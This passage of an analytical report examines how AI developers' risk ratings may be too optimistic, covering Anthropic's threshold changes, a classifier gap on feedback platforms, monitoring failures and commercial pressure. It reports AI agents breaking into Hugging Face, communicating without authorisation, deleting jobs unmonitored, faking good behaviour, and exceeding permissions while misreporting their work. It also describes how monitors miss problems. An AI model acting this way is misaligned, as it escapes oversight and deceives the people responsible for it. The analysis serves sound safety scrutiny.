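The first answers overstate the number of believers. Correcting only the alarming answers then makes the count too low, because an average of 0.8 believers gave the reassuring answer by mistake and nobody asks them about it. This undercount occurs even if the follow-up is fair and everyone answers it honestly. METR also raised the possibility that employees would feel more pressure to imply low risk in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them strongly, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

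In the real survey, the follow-up left no confirmed believers, so it probably didn't miss many. Suppose Anthropic interpreted all five answers correctly and one of the other eleven respondents was a believer who had answered wrongly. Then five of the fifteen non-believers had also answered wrongly, an error rate of one in three. If believers made mistakes at the same rate, a lone believer had a one in three chance of answering wrongly, but the chance that two believers would both do so is only about one in eight. The follow-up might have missed a believer or two, but the 50 percent option is the more serious flaw. If five of the sixteen people misunderstood the question, the reassuring answers are less reliable too.

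### Why METR still agreed with the rating

METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic also privately showed METR other evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this evidence meaningful, but not sufficient without the tests and the record of public use.

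Some of METR's evidence didn't exist in February, when Anthropic had just released the model, so the rating was better supported when METR endorsed it than when Anthropic made it. Public use is also an imperfect guide to this danger, because a developer would probably automate its own research first, out of public view.

Among the problems METR found, the wording of the survey, the selective follow-up, the miscounted answer and the missing "modest" all made the model look less capable or the result look firmer. The small sample and the doubts about calibration could have produced an error in either direction. We would expect this pattern if the rating were biased toward optimism, but one survey is weak evidence about developers in general.

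### Judgement in the August report

By August, the evidence on automated research had become less reassuring. According to The Next Web, Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and its clearest tests were saturated. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes how the company now rated the risk "low", with less confidence than before.

Anthropic had also added a harder test, CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release, scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. This is an improvement on the reports Stein-Perlman criticised, because readers know in advance which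 score should worry them. However, the February model passed the line of 0.6 and the rating didn't change, so readers can't be sure what Anthropic would do if a model reached 85 percent. The models can probably diagnose a larger share of all such problems than the scores suggest, because Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably.

Staff opinion had moved too. thezvi notes that many engineers were starting to say AI could replace junior employees within several months. In February Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher and therefore couldn't automate research. If its staff no longer accept that premise, the company has to argue that replacing junior researchers is still far from replacing everyone. That may well be true, but showing it requires evidence about senior researchers' work, which is harder to test.

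Judgement can also make a rating more cautious. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating in August. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it was uncertain. Senior people had argued on both sides, according to Claude's review of the draft, which Anthropic requested and The Next Web describes.

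thezvi thinks the lower rating was never really available. One of the eight claims puts the risk from misalignment that somebody causes deliberately at "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium", though without strict definitions of these labels neither side can easily show that the other is wrong.

### Changing the threshold

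A developer can also change a model's rating by redefining the threshold, without learning anything new about the model. Anthropic, which lists its changes at the end of its policy, stopped specifying in advance in October 2024 which tests would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. It would instead make a case that the model was far enough below the threshold, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too conservative. Reaching the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help would now prompt more testing but no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had come to believe they weren't needed at that level. Both changes may have been sensible, but they left more to judgement.

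The most disputed change concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Since 26 May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to such weapons. Anthropic says the model would have to enable a well-resourced team to do everything from designing the weapon to deploying it, without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred. Such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The weapon would have to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

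Anthropic says it changed the wording because the new version better tracks the threat it is concerned about. The new wording is also more precise than the old phrase "significantly help", since almost any good reference work might significantly help somebody, and two assessors could easily disagree about what counts as significant. The new definition also compares the team with one that has only the AI models of 2023. This is cautious, because a comparison with last year's models could make each new model's contribution look small.

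The new threshold can miss a model that greatly increases the danger without substituting for a specialist. Suppose a team has a 1 percent chance of success without AI and a 5 percent chance with it. The model has made success five times as likely, but if the team still needs the specialist, the model hasn't reached the threshold. thezvi thinks it's reasonable to treat scarce expertise no longer being a barrier as the main scenario, but he worries about Anthropic looking only at that scenario. He also thinks a team may be stuck on one or a few specific problems, in which case a little help could make a large difference.

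Anthropic's August verdict depends on this distinction. The company wrote that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web. That conclusion would have been hard to justify under the old wording. Yet Anthropic again rated the risk from novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty, according to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull. Anyone comparing only the February and August ratings would therefore see no change.

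thezvi also objects on principle, because safety frameworks began as promises made in advance. He accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to adopt strict ones. But he wants much better reasons for a change when a model is about to cross the line, and he wants developers to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. He doesn't show that Anthropic changed this threshold to let a model through. The company also put very strict filters on biological topics in Mythos 5, so its protections were tighter than the verdict on novel weapons might suggest.

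The threshold for automated research has changed even more. In March 2025, Anthropic set one threshold at fully automating entry-level research and another at dramatically accelerating progress. Under the July 2026 policy, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic has dropped the entry-level threshold but says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured ones.

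Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If progress is normally ninefold a year, counting both computing power and better methods, a doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling one input doesn't necessarily double the output. METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up therefore can't simply be compared with the threshold of two.

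In July Anthropic also decided that AI doesn't reach the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose progress would fall to half its former pace without AI, and AI brings it back to where it was. AI has then doubled the pace people could achieve alone, but the observed pace hasn't changed. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. That reasoning depends on the slowdown continuing to cancel out AI's contribution. If the causes of the slowdown went away, progress could accelerate quickly, and Anthropic would have had no warning from its threshold.

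thezvi finds the new wording on automated research harder to follow but acceptable. Even after a reasonable change, though, readers need a way to compare the verdicts. A developer could provide one fairly cheaply by giving its verdict under both the old and the new wording in the first report after a change. Anthropic came close to doing so for novel weapons when it acknowledged that its models may provide significant uplift.

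## Hazards that the assessment leaves out

However a developer words its thresholds, they only cover dangers that somebody has thought to assess. If a developer adds up the risks of the hazards on its list, leaving one out can only make the total too low, because a hazard's risk can't be less than zero. Suppose a developer lists three hazards, each with a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and states a total of 0.03 percent. If there is a fourth hazard with a chance of 0.05 percent, the true total is about 0.08 percent, and assessing the first three more carefully won't correct the error.

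The final rating could still be too high if the developer overstated the hazards it did list or if assessors overlooked a safeguard. But a developer knows its own safeguards and has good reason to mention them, so it probably forgets safeguards less often than hazards.

Some omissions are deliberate, and readers can at least allow for the ones they know about. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, points out that criminal hacking influenced the report more than anything else but has no chapter, rating or threshold in it. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on its own initiative. Anthropic counted this evidence under misalignment. thezvi understands the argument that hacking alone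 isn't catastrophic enough to need its own chapter, but thinks a developer has to deal with it in practice.

Dangers that an assessment leaves out are harder to allow for. In its chapter on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its "threat modeling is sufficient". The company considers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or planting flaws in code to help a future model, but leaves out honest mistakes and careless work. thezvi objects that most of what went wrong at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was incidental rather than deliberate harm. He also doubts that ruling out eight dangers rules out the rest. A developer's success against dangers it prepared for is poor evidence about a danger it didn't foresee. It would be better evidence if the developer had built its safeguards before anyone wrote the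 list, because the eight would then be more like a sample of unforeseen dangers.

thezvi is more willing to accept a list for weapons, since making one involves a fairly fixed set of obstacles. But it was in its assessment of weapons that Anthropic made its most serious known omission.

### Eleven months without filters

People working for outside vendors use Anthropic's human feedback platforms to talk to Claude and judge its answers. In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but The Next Web reports that those classifiers didn't run on any of the feedback platforms' traffic until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 users had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than just rate a fixed set of answers.

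Anthropic left the vetting of these people to the vendors. According to the risk report, many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the kind of attacker in Anthropic's threat model for known weapons. Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor. A red-teaming role, which involves trying to provoke harmful answers, would have been enough.

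The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and switched off the logging of whatever they flagged, so there was no record of the dangerous conversations that got through.

Anthropic's February report didn't consider the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. It identified the right danger, described the likely attacker in detail and listed Anthropic's protections, but Anthropic hadn't checked that those protections covered everyone who could talk to the models. Anthropic has since raised its February rating for this danger from "very low" to "low".

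After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message that people had sent during those eleven months.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading reported |
| From deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| From everyone else | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

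Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the company reasons that meaningful help with a bioweapon requires repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi agrees that sustained use is more dangerous, but he thinks a single conversation could also help substantially.

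The search is good evidence against widespread misuse because it covered every message rather than a sample. It's weaker evidence against one careful attacker, because Sonnet 5 could have missed a question disguised as ordinary biology. Staff checked only a random sample of 30 of the flagged red-teaming transcripts. They found no misuse, but at the 95 percent confidence level, almost a tenth of the group could still have involved misuse. Misuse would also be hardest to recognise in this group, because an attacker with a red-teaming job would have had an excellent excuse for asking about pathogens.

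### Why one gap suggests others

Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is sensible, mainly because the gap lasted so long. Suppose that one such gap opens each year on average, at random times, and that each takes eleven months to find. At any moment there are about 0.9 undiscovered gaps on average, and the chance of at least one is about 60 percent. If each gap took one month to find, that chance would be about 8 percent. The real rate is unknown, but a developer that is slow to notice failures should expect to have some it hasn't noticed yet.

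Anthropic has had other failures that its routine checks didn't catch promptly:

| Failure | What brought it to light |
|---|---|
| Contractors used an improperly obtained key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without biological classifiers for about two weeks | An outside tip |
| An employee's agents ran without monitoring or permission checks on computers with very sensitive resources | One of them deleted a large number of jobs |
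| Records of models faking good behaviour got into the training data because filters had been wrongly configured for several model generations | An investigation of a recent model's behaviour |
| Models reached real systems during hacking tests, starting in April 2026 | A review that began in July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure |

Anthropic thinks the agent in the deleted-jobs case was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. As ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. Fixing such a gap makes the model safer from then on, but the company may still be unable to find out what happened before the fix.

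These examples don't show that Anthropic is more careless than its competitors. A company that searches harder and publishes more will appear to have more failures, and The Next Web says no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. thezvi thinks the rate of mistakes is no worse than he would have expected. Anthropic has begun to close some of the gaps. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its best models as agents, and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

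### A warning that OpenAI did not escalate

A hazard can also be missing from an assessment because the people who know about it don't tell the assessors, or don't realise that it matters. According to a letter that the US congressman Greg Casar sent to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September 2026, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the company's models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody escalated the significance of this warning. That was several weeks before the Hugging Face break-in in July. Casar (2026) attributes the admission to OpenAI's own report on the break-in.

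The feedback platforms and this warning call for different remedies. Anthropic needed someone to think of checking the platforms. A team at OpenAI had already seen the relevant behaviour, so a better way to report it to the people judging the risk might have been enough. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic, or at Irregular, a company involved in its tests, had also noticed anything odd before Anthropic began its review on 23 July. He complained that Anthropic's first reply didn't address the question.

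The danger was not necessarily obvious in May. Staff see many odd results, most of them harmless, and if they escalated every one, the assessors would have no time to examine any properly. Anthropic faces the same problem with its internal monitoring. Its staff read around 50 records of suspicious model behaviour a week, after software has filtered out the rest. thezvi reports that this filtering reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases Anthropic measured it also discarded most of the genuine problems. A developer can reduce this loss by having staff read a random sample of what the filter discards. The developer could also require teams to report any behaviour that contradicts an assumption in the current risk report, even if they think it harmless. For example, a team would have to report seeing supposedly isolated agents exchange messages.

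### The chance that the argument is flawed

Assessors can't put a number on a hazard they haven't thought of, but they can estimate how often arguments like theirs turn out to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a stated risk is only as good as the argument behind it. They therefore divide the total into the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed:

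total risk = P(catastrophe, if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer states a risk of 0.01 percent, there is a 5 percent chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is 2 percent. Then:

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.001 = 0.001095

The total is about 0.11 percent, eleven times the stated figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer used better tests to reduce the stated risk to zero, the total would still be 0.1 percent unless the chance of a flaw also changed. Halving that chance, perhaps by paying people to look for a flaw, would reduce the total to about 0.06 percent.

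A risk assessment may be flawed in its theory, its simplified model of the situation, or its calculations. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert, a mistake that checking their arithmetic would not have caught.

The answer depends heavily on the two new inputs, and a developer could reasonably challenge both. The table keeps the stated risk at 0.01 percent.

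| Chance of a flaw | Total if risk when flawed is 0.1% | If it is 2% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011% | 0.030% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.015% | 0.11% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 0.028% | 0.41% | 2.0% |

The chance that an argument is flawed should be estimated from the record of similar arguments, if there is one. Anthropic has changed one of the four ratings in its February report because the assessment had left out a hazard. One in four is far more than 5 percent, but four ratings from one company are a tiny sample, and the change was only from "very low" to "low". A flaw should count only if it undermines the conclusion. METR found several faults in Anthropic's argument about automated research and still agreed with the rating.

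The risk when the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. It is an average over all the ways the argument could fail, including those in which the model isn't dangerous, so it has to come from other evidence, such as how often people attempt an attack. That evidence can leave a wide range of estimates. For novel weapons, thezvi reports that Anthropic put the chance of an attempt by each threat actor at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 for each actor, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. The overall estimates he quotes run from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000 per decade, which would correspond to about ten actors. He thinks even the high end is too low, partly because Anthropic gives too little weight to accidental release.

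The inputs are so uncertain that a critic could make almost any low rating look alarming by choosing large numbers. A critic could also count the same doubt twice, because a developer may already have raised its rating to allow for errors in its argument. Anthropic allowed for such errors in August when it rated misalignment risk "low" instead of "very low". thezvi agrees that the uncertainty alone would justify "low", even if he accepted all of Anthropic's central claims.

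The formula is still a useful check on very low ratings. If the stated risk is 0.01 percent, a mistake can have overstated the risk by at most 0.01 percentage points, but it could have understated it by many times that. In the example where the risk is 2 percent if the argument is flawed, the total stays below 0.02 percent only if the chance of a flaw is below about 0.5 percent. A developer's arguments would have to be sound about 199 times in 200, and no developer has published nearly enough ratings to demonstrate that.

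### Arguing first that the system is unsafe

Assessors who expect a system to be safe may not look hard for flaws. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people aboard died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the British government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

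The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence the year before the accident. It should have been the best opportunity to find this danger. But BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", and Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case "missed the key dangers". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The safety case became paperwork to support what people already believed. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's view and discount evidence against it.

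AI developers risk the same bias when they cite months of public use without a catastrophe. Such a record can help rule out harms that would happen often and in public, but it is weak evidence against hazards that need a rare combination of events. Because the accident required such a combination, a hot pipe and a fuel system could coexist for decades before they killed anyone.

Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases for arguing that an aircraft is safe instead of examining what could make it unsafe, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases". An AI developer could apply this by having a separate team write the strongest case that a model is dangerous before anyone drafts the rating. Those who believe the model is safe would then have to answer each point with evidence, and any point they couldn't answer would count towards the rating. The order matters because a team that starts from a draft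 rating of "very low" will tend to look for faults in the draft and may never consider the hazards it omits.

Anthropic already does some of this. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking its internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. thezvi reports that none was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. He first took this as good news, then decided it wasn't, because the known weaknesses were worse.

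A team arguing that a model is unsafe can also fail to imagine a hazard. However, it could have found the gap on the feedback platforms without imagining an attacker. It would have needed a list of every route by which people reach the models, taken from computing records because whoever wrote the risk report might forget a route. It could then have sent through each route a harmless message designed to trigger the biological filter, and checked whether the filter blocked and logged it. That test would have failed on the feedback platforms from May 2025 onwards.

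## Commercial and organisational pressure on the conclusion

A team that argues a model is unsafe is also asking its employer to delay a product, restrict it or spend more on protecting it. The incentive to avoid that conclusion can affect a rating without anybody lying. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. It's much easier to show that developers have this incentive than to show that it changed a particular rating, because an honest reading of ambiguous evidence could have produced the same rating.

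### What crossing a threshold costs

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings have made its products less useful to some customers. When it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first. It then tightened the default restrictions for GPT-6.2. Infobae reports that both versions of GPT-6.2 are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, and that OpenAI admits to limiting some legitimate research on software flaws. Before using GPT-6.2 Astra more widely inside the company, OpenAI also improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that can monitor and stop the models' tasks.

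In the post that introduced its February policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had implemented its safeguards against known weapons "at reasonable costs", but it expected higher levels of protection to be much harder. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND described one security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

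Delay is also expensive. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that the company's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company's agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity is available.

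A developer that delays a new model keeps selling its older ones, so it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the blog thezvi, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a new model raised monthly revenue by 10 percent, each month of delay would cost $560 million. The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the actual loss could be much higher if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

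### How an honest rating can become optimistic

The simplest way for commercial pressure to make a risk rating too optimistic is to shorten testing. Suppose testers have a 5 percent chance of finding a certain dangerous behaviour on any given day. They have about a 79 percent chance of finding it within thirty days, but only about a 23 percent chance within five. In both cases, the testers may truthfully report that they found nothing. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if the developer publishes how long the testers had.

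An incentive can also change how much evidence people demand before they accept the costly answer. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *C* the cost to the company of treating it as dangerous, and *L* what the company would lose in lawsuits, customers and reputation if it released a dangerous model without further protection. If the protection works, a company that minimises its own expected losses will act when:

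*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

With *C* at $0.5 billion and *L* at $5 billion, the company acts when the probability exceeds 10 percent. If the harm to everybody is $50 billion, the public would want it to act at 1 percent. For a model with a 4 percent chance of being dangerous, the company and the public could agree about the evidence and still disagree about what to do. If the company reports its decision as "threshold not reached", readers will mistake this for a statement about the model. Even employees who never do this calculation may ask for stronger proof of an answer that would delay a launch.

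People also tend to recheck results they dislike more than results they welcome. Anthropic's selective follow-up to its February survey is an example.

Dissent can weaken as a report passes through several drafts. A tester's judgement that a model is probably dangerous may become "some uncertainty remains" through edits that each seemed reasonable. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public documents whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

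### Documented disagreement and alleged haste

Anthropic's August risk report gives an unusual view of this process because the company published criticism of its own draft. Anthropic had given a Claude model access to internal documents and discussions and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The Next Web reports that Claude called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic had also removed one incident entirely. Claude considered that incident among the most informative about the model's alignment, and thought the company could have described it in general terms.

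Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, given more time, it would have been worthwhile to address two of the three in more detail. For lack of time, then, it issued a risk report that it knew was somewhat too reassuring in places. The cause may not have been a commercial deadline, because Anthropic's own policy requires a report every three to six months. Readers got the criticisms along with the report, which is considerably better than getting the report alone.

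Anthropic's February policy has some protections for dissent. People other than the drafters review each risk report for weaknesses, and most staff can read the unredacted final version. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. These measures make it harder to hide a disagreement, though the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can still overrule dissenters.

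The evidence that tests have been shortened is closer to an allegation. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside testers had recently been given only days to assess models, compared with several months before. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient, partly automated tests. Both accounts could be true, and a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. To settle whether the new tests are as good, OpenAI would have to show that they find the same problems.

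Former employees have made broader accusations. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had come second to products. He was well placed to judge, and his statement shows a serious disagreement about priorities, but it doesn't identify a risk rating that OpenAI changed for commercial reasons.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that new models could arrive so quickly that it has too little time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This is a warning about a possible risk, not an admission that Anthropic has already cut its tests short.

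### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

The best-documented change under competitive pressure is to Anthropic's promise about how it would handle a dangerous model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

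In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with conditional promises. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
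| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that one competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the most likely race, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak protections. Anthropic promises no delay in that case. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

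The strength of this argument depends on what competitors would do. If they wouldn't slow down, and the careful developer's safety research depends on having the best models, a pause could make things worse. If a pause would persuade others to slow down or prompt governments to act, Anthropic has given up a valuable opportunity by not pausing. Every developer can also make this argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers.

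Anthropic had another reason. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence to persuade other companies and governments. Instead it found its models in a "zone of ambiguity", where they passed most quick biology tests but the evidence didn't establish that the risk was high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

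Anthropic says it could have kept its old structure by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Weakening a promise openly is more honest than keeping it in name only. However, the company changed the pledge when it thought the pledge was becoming likely to conflict with competition, which is when a promise made in advance would have been most useful.

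Dropping the pledge may have made the ratings franker. When finding that a model had reached a threshold could mean stopping development, everybody involved had a strong reason to find that it hadn't. A strict policy can therefore encourage optimistic ratings. Milder consequences make it easier to admit that a model is dangerous, but they may also provide less protection. Some pressure remains under the new promises, because Anthropic must still judge whether a model is highly capable and whether the company has a significant lead, and either judgment could lead to a delay.

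The February policy does help separate the rating from the decision to release. Anthropic says it will acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms even if its model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If it relies heavily on that comparison to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, must approve the report. Anthropic could then write that a model is dangerous and release it anyway, which would at least tell the public what it believed. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

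### Drug trials, banks and the Space Shuttle

Researchers have measured the effect of similar incentives in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined earlier comparisons of drug and medical device studies. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable effectiveness results roughly a quarter more often than other studies, and favourable overall conclusions about a third more often. Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often.

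The usual checks on study quality didn't explain the difference, because sponsored studies weren't generally worse at things like randomising patients. The bias may have entered through other choices, such as which treatment to compare the drug with. Some of the difference could also have arisen without bias, if companies mainly pay for trials of drugs that are likely to work.

This is a useful warning for AI, because a developer might run each test competently and still choose tests that favour its model. But the size of the effect in medicine can't be applied to AI. A favourable drug trial is usually evidence that a treatment works, whereas a favourable risk rating is a judgement that a danger is small. Medicine also has many trials without industry funding for comparison, while AI has no similar collection of independent ratings.

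Banks are closer to AI developers in one important respect, because large banks may use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. Regulators use those estimates to help determine how much capital each bank must hold, so a lower estimate saves the bank money. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos compared different banks' estimates for the same borrower in a shared loan. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks. Because the borrower was the same, differences in the quality of the banks' customers couldn't explain the gap.

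If AI developers respond as the banks did, their ratings should be most optimistic where a threshold is near and crossing it would be most expensive. Testing this would require several organisations to rate the same model, as the banks rated the same borrower. Bank estimates also cover many loans, some of which default, so errors eventually become visible. A developer rating the chance of a catastrophe gets no such correction, so a larger bias might persist.

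The physicist Richard Feynman found the largest difference in risk estimates when he investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones. The two groups differed by 3 on the logarithmic scale used for risk ratings above.

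NASA flew 110 more missions after Challenger and lost one shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in those missions would have been about 0.1 percent. The engineers' estimate fits much better, even though NASA had since improved the shuttle.

Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to reassure the government to secure funding, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. An AI company could have either problem, and publishing the range of its technical staff's estimates beside the official rating would help to reveal both. But the Shuttle is a single case that became famous because of a disaster, so we can't infer from it how often managers are more optimistic than engineers, or by how much.

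### Why a developer might prefer caution

A developer also loses money if it misses a danger. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the company could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, and that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business. Both losses increase *L* in the formula, so the company should act at a lower probability of danger. The filing also explains that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The financial incentives are weaker for the worst catastrophes, since a company can't lose more than it is worth, however large the harm.

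OpenAI gave the clearest example of commercial restraint in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The news came at an awkward time to withdraw a flagship product, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

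Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between usefulness and safety. The model was less "lazy" on difficult tasks than before, but making it more persistent conflicted with keeping it within its authorised limits. OpenAI chose the safer option and accepted a delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months after the decision.

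This is evidence that developers don't always put sales first, but we can't infer much from it about their ratings of catastrophic risk. Customers dislike a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix these faults. It was also under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and another of its models had accessed an Australian health database. A developer has less to gain from fixing a danger that its customers would never notice, such as a small increase in the chance that somebody makes a biological weapon.

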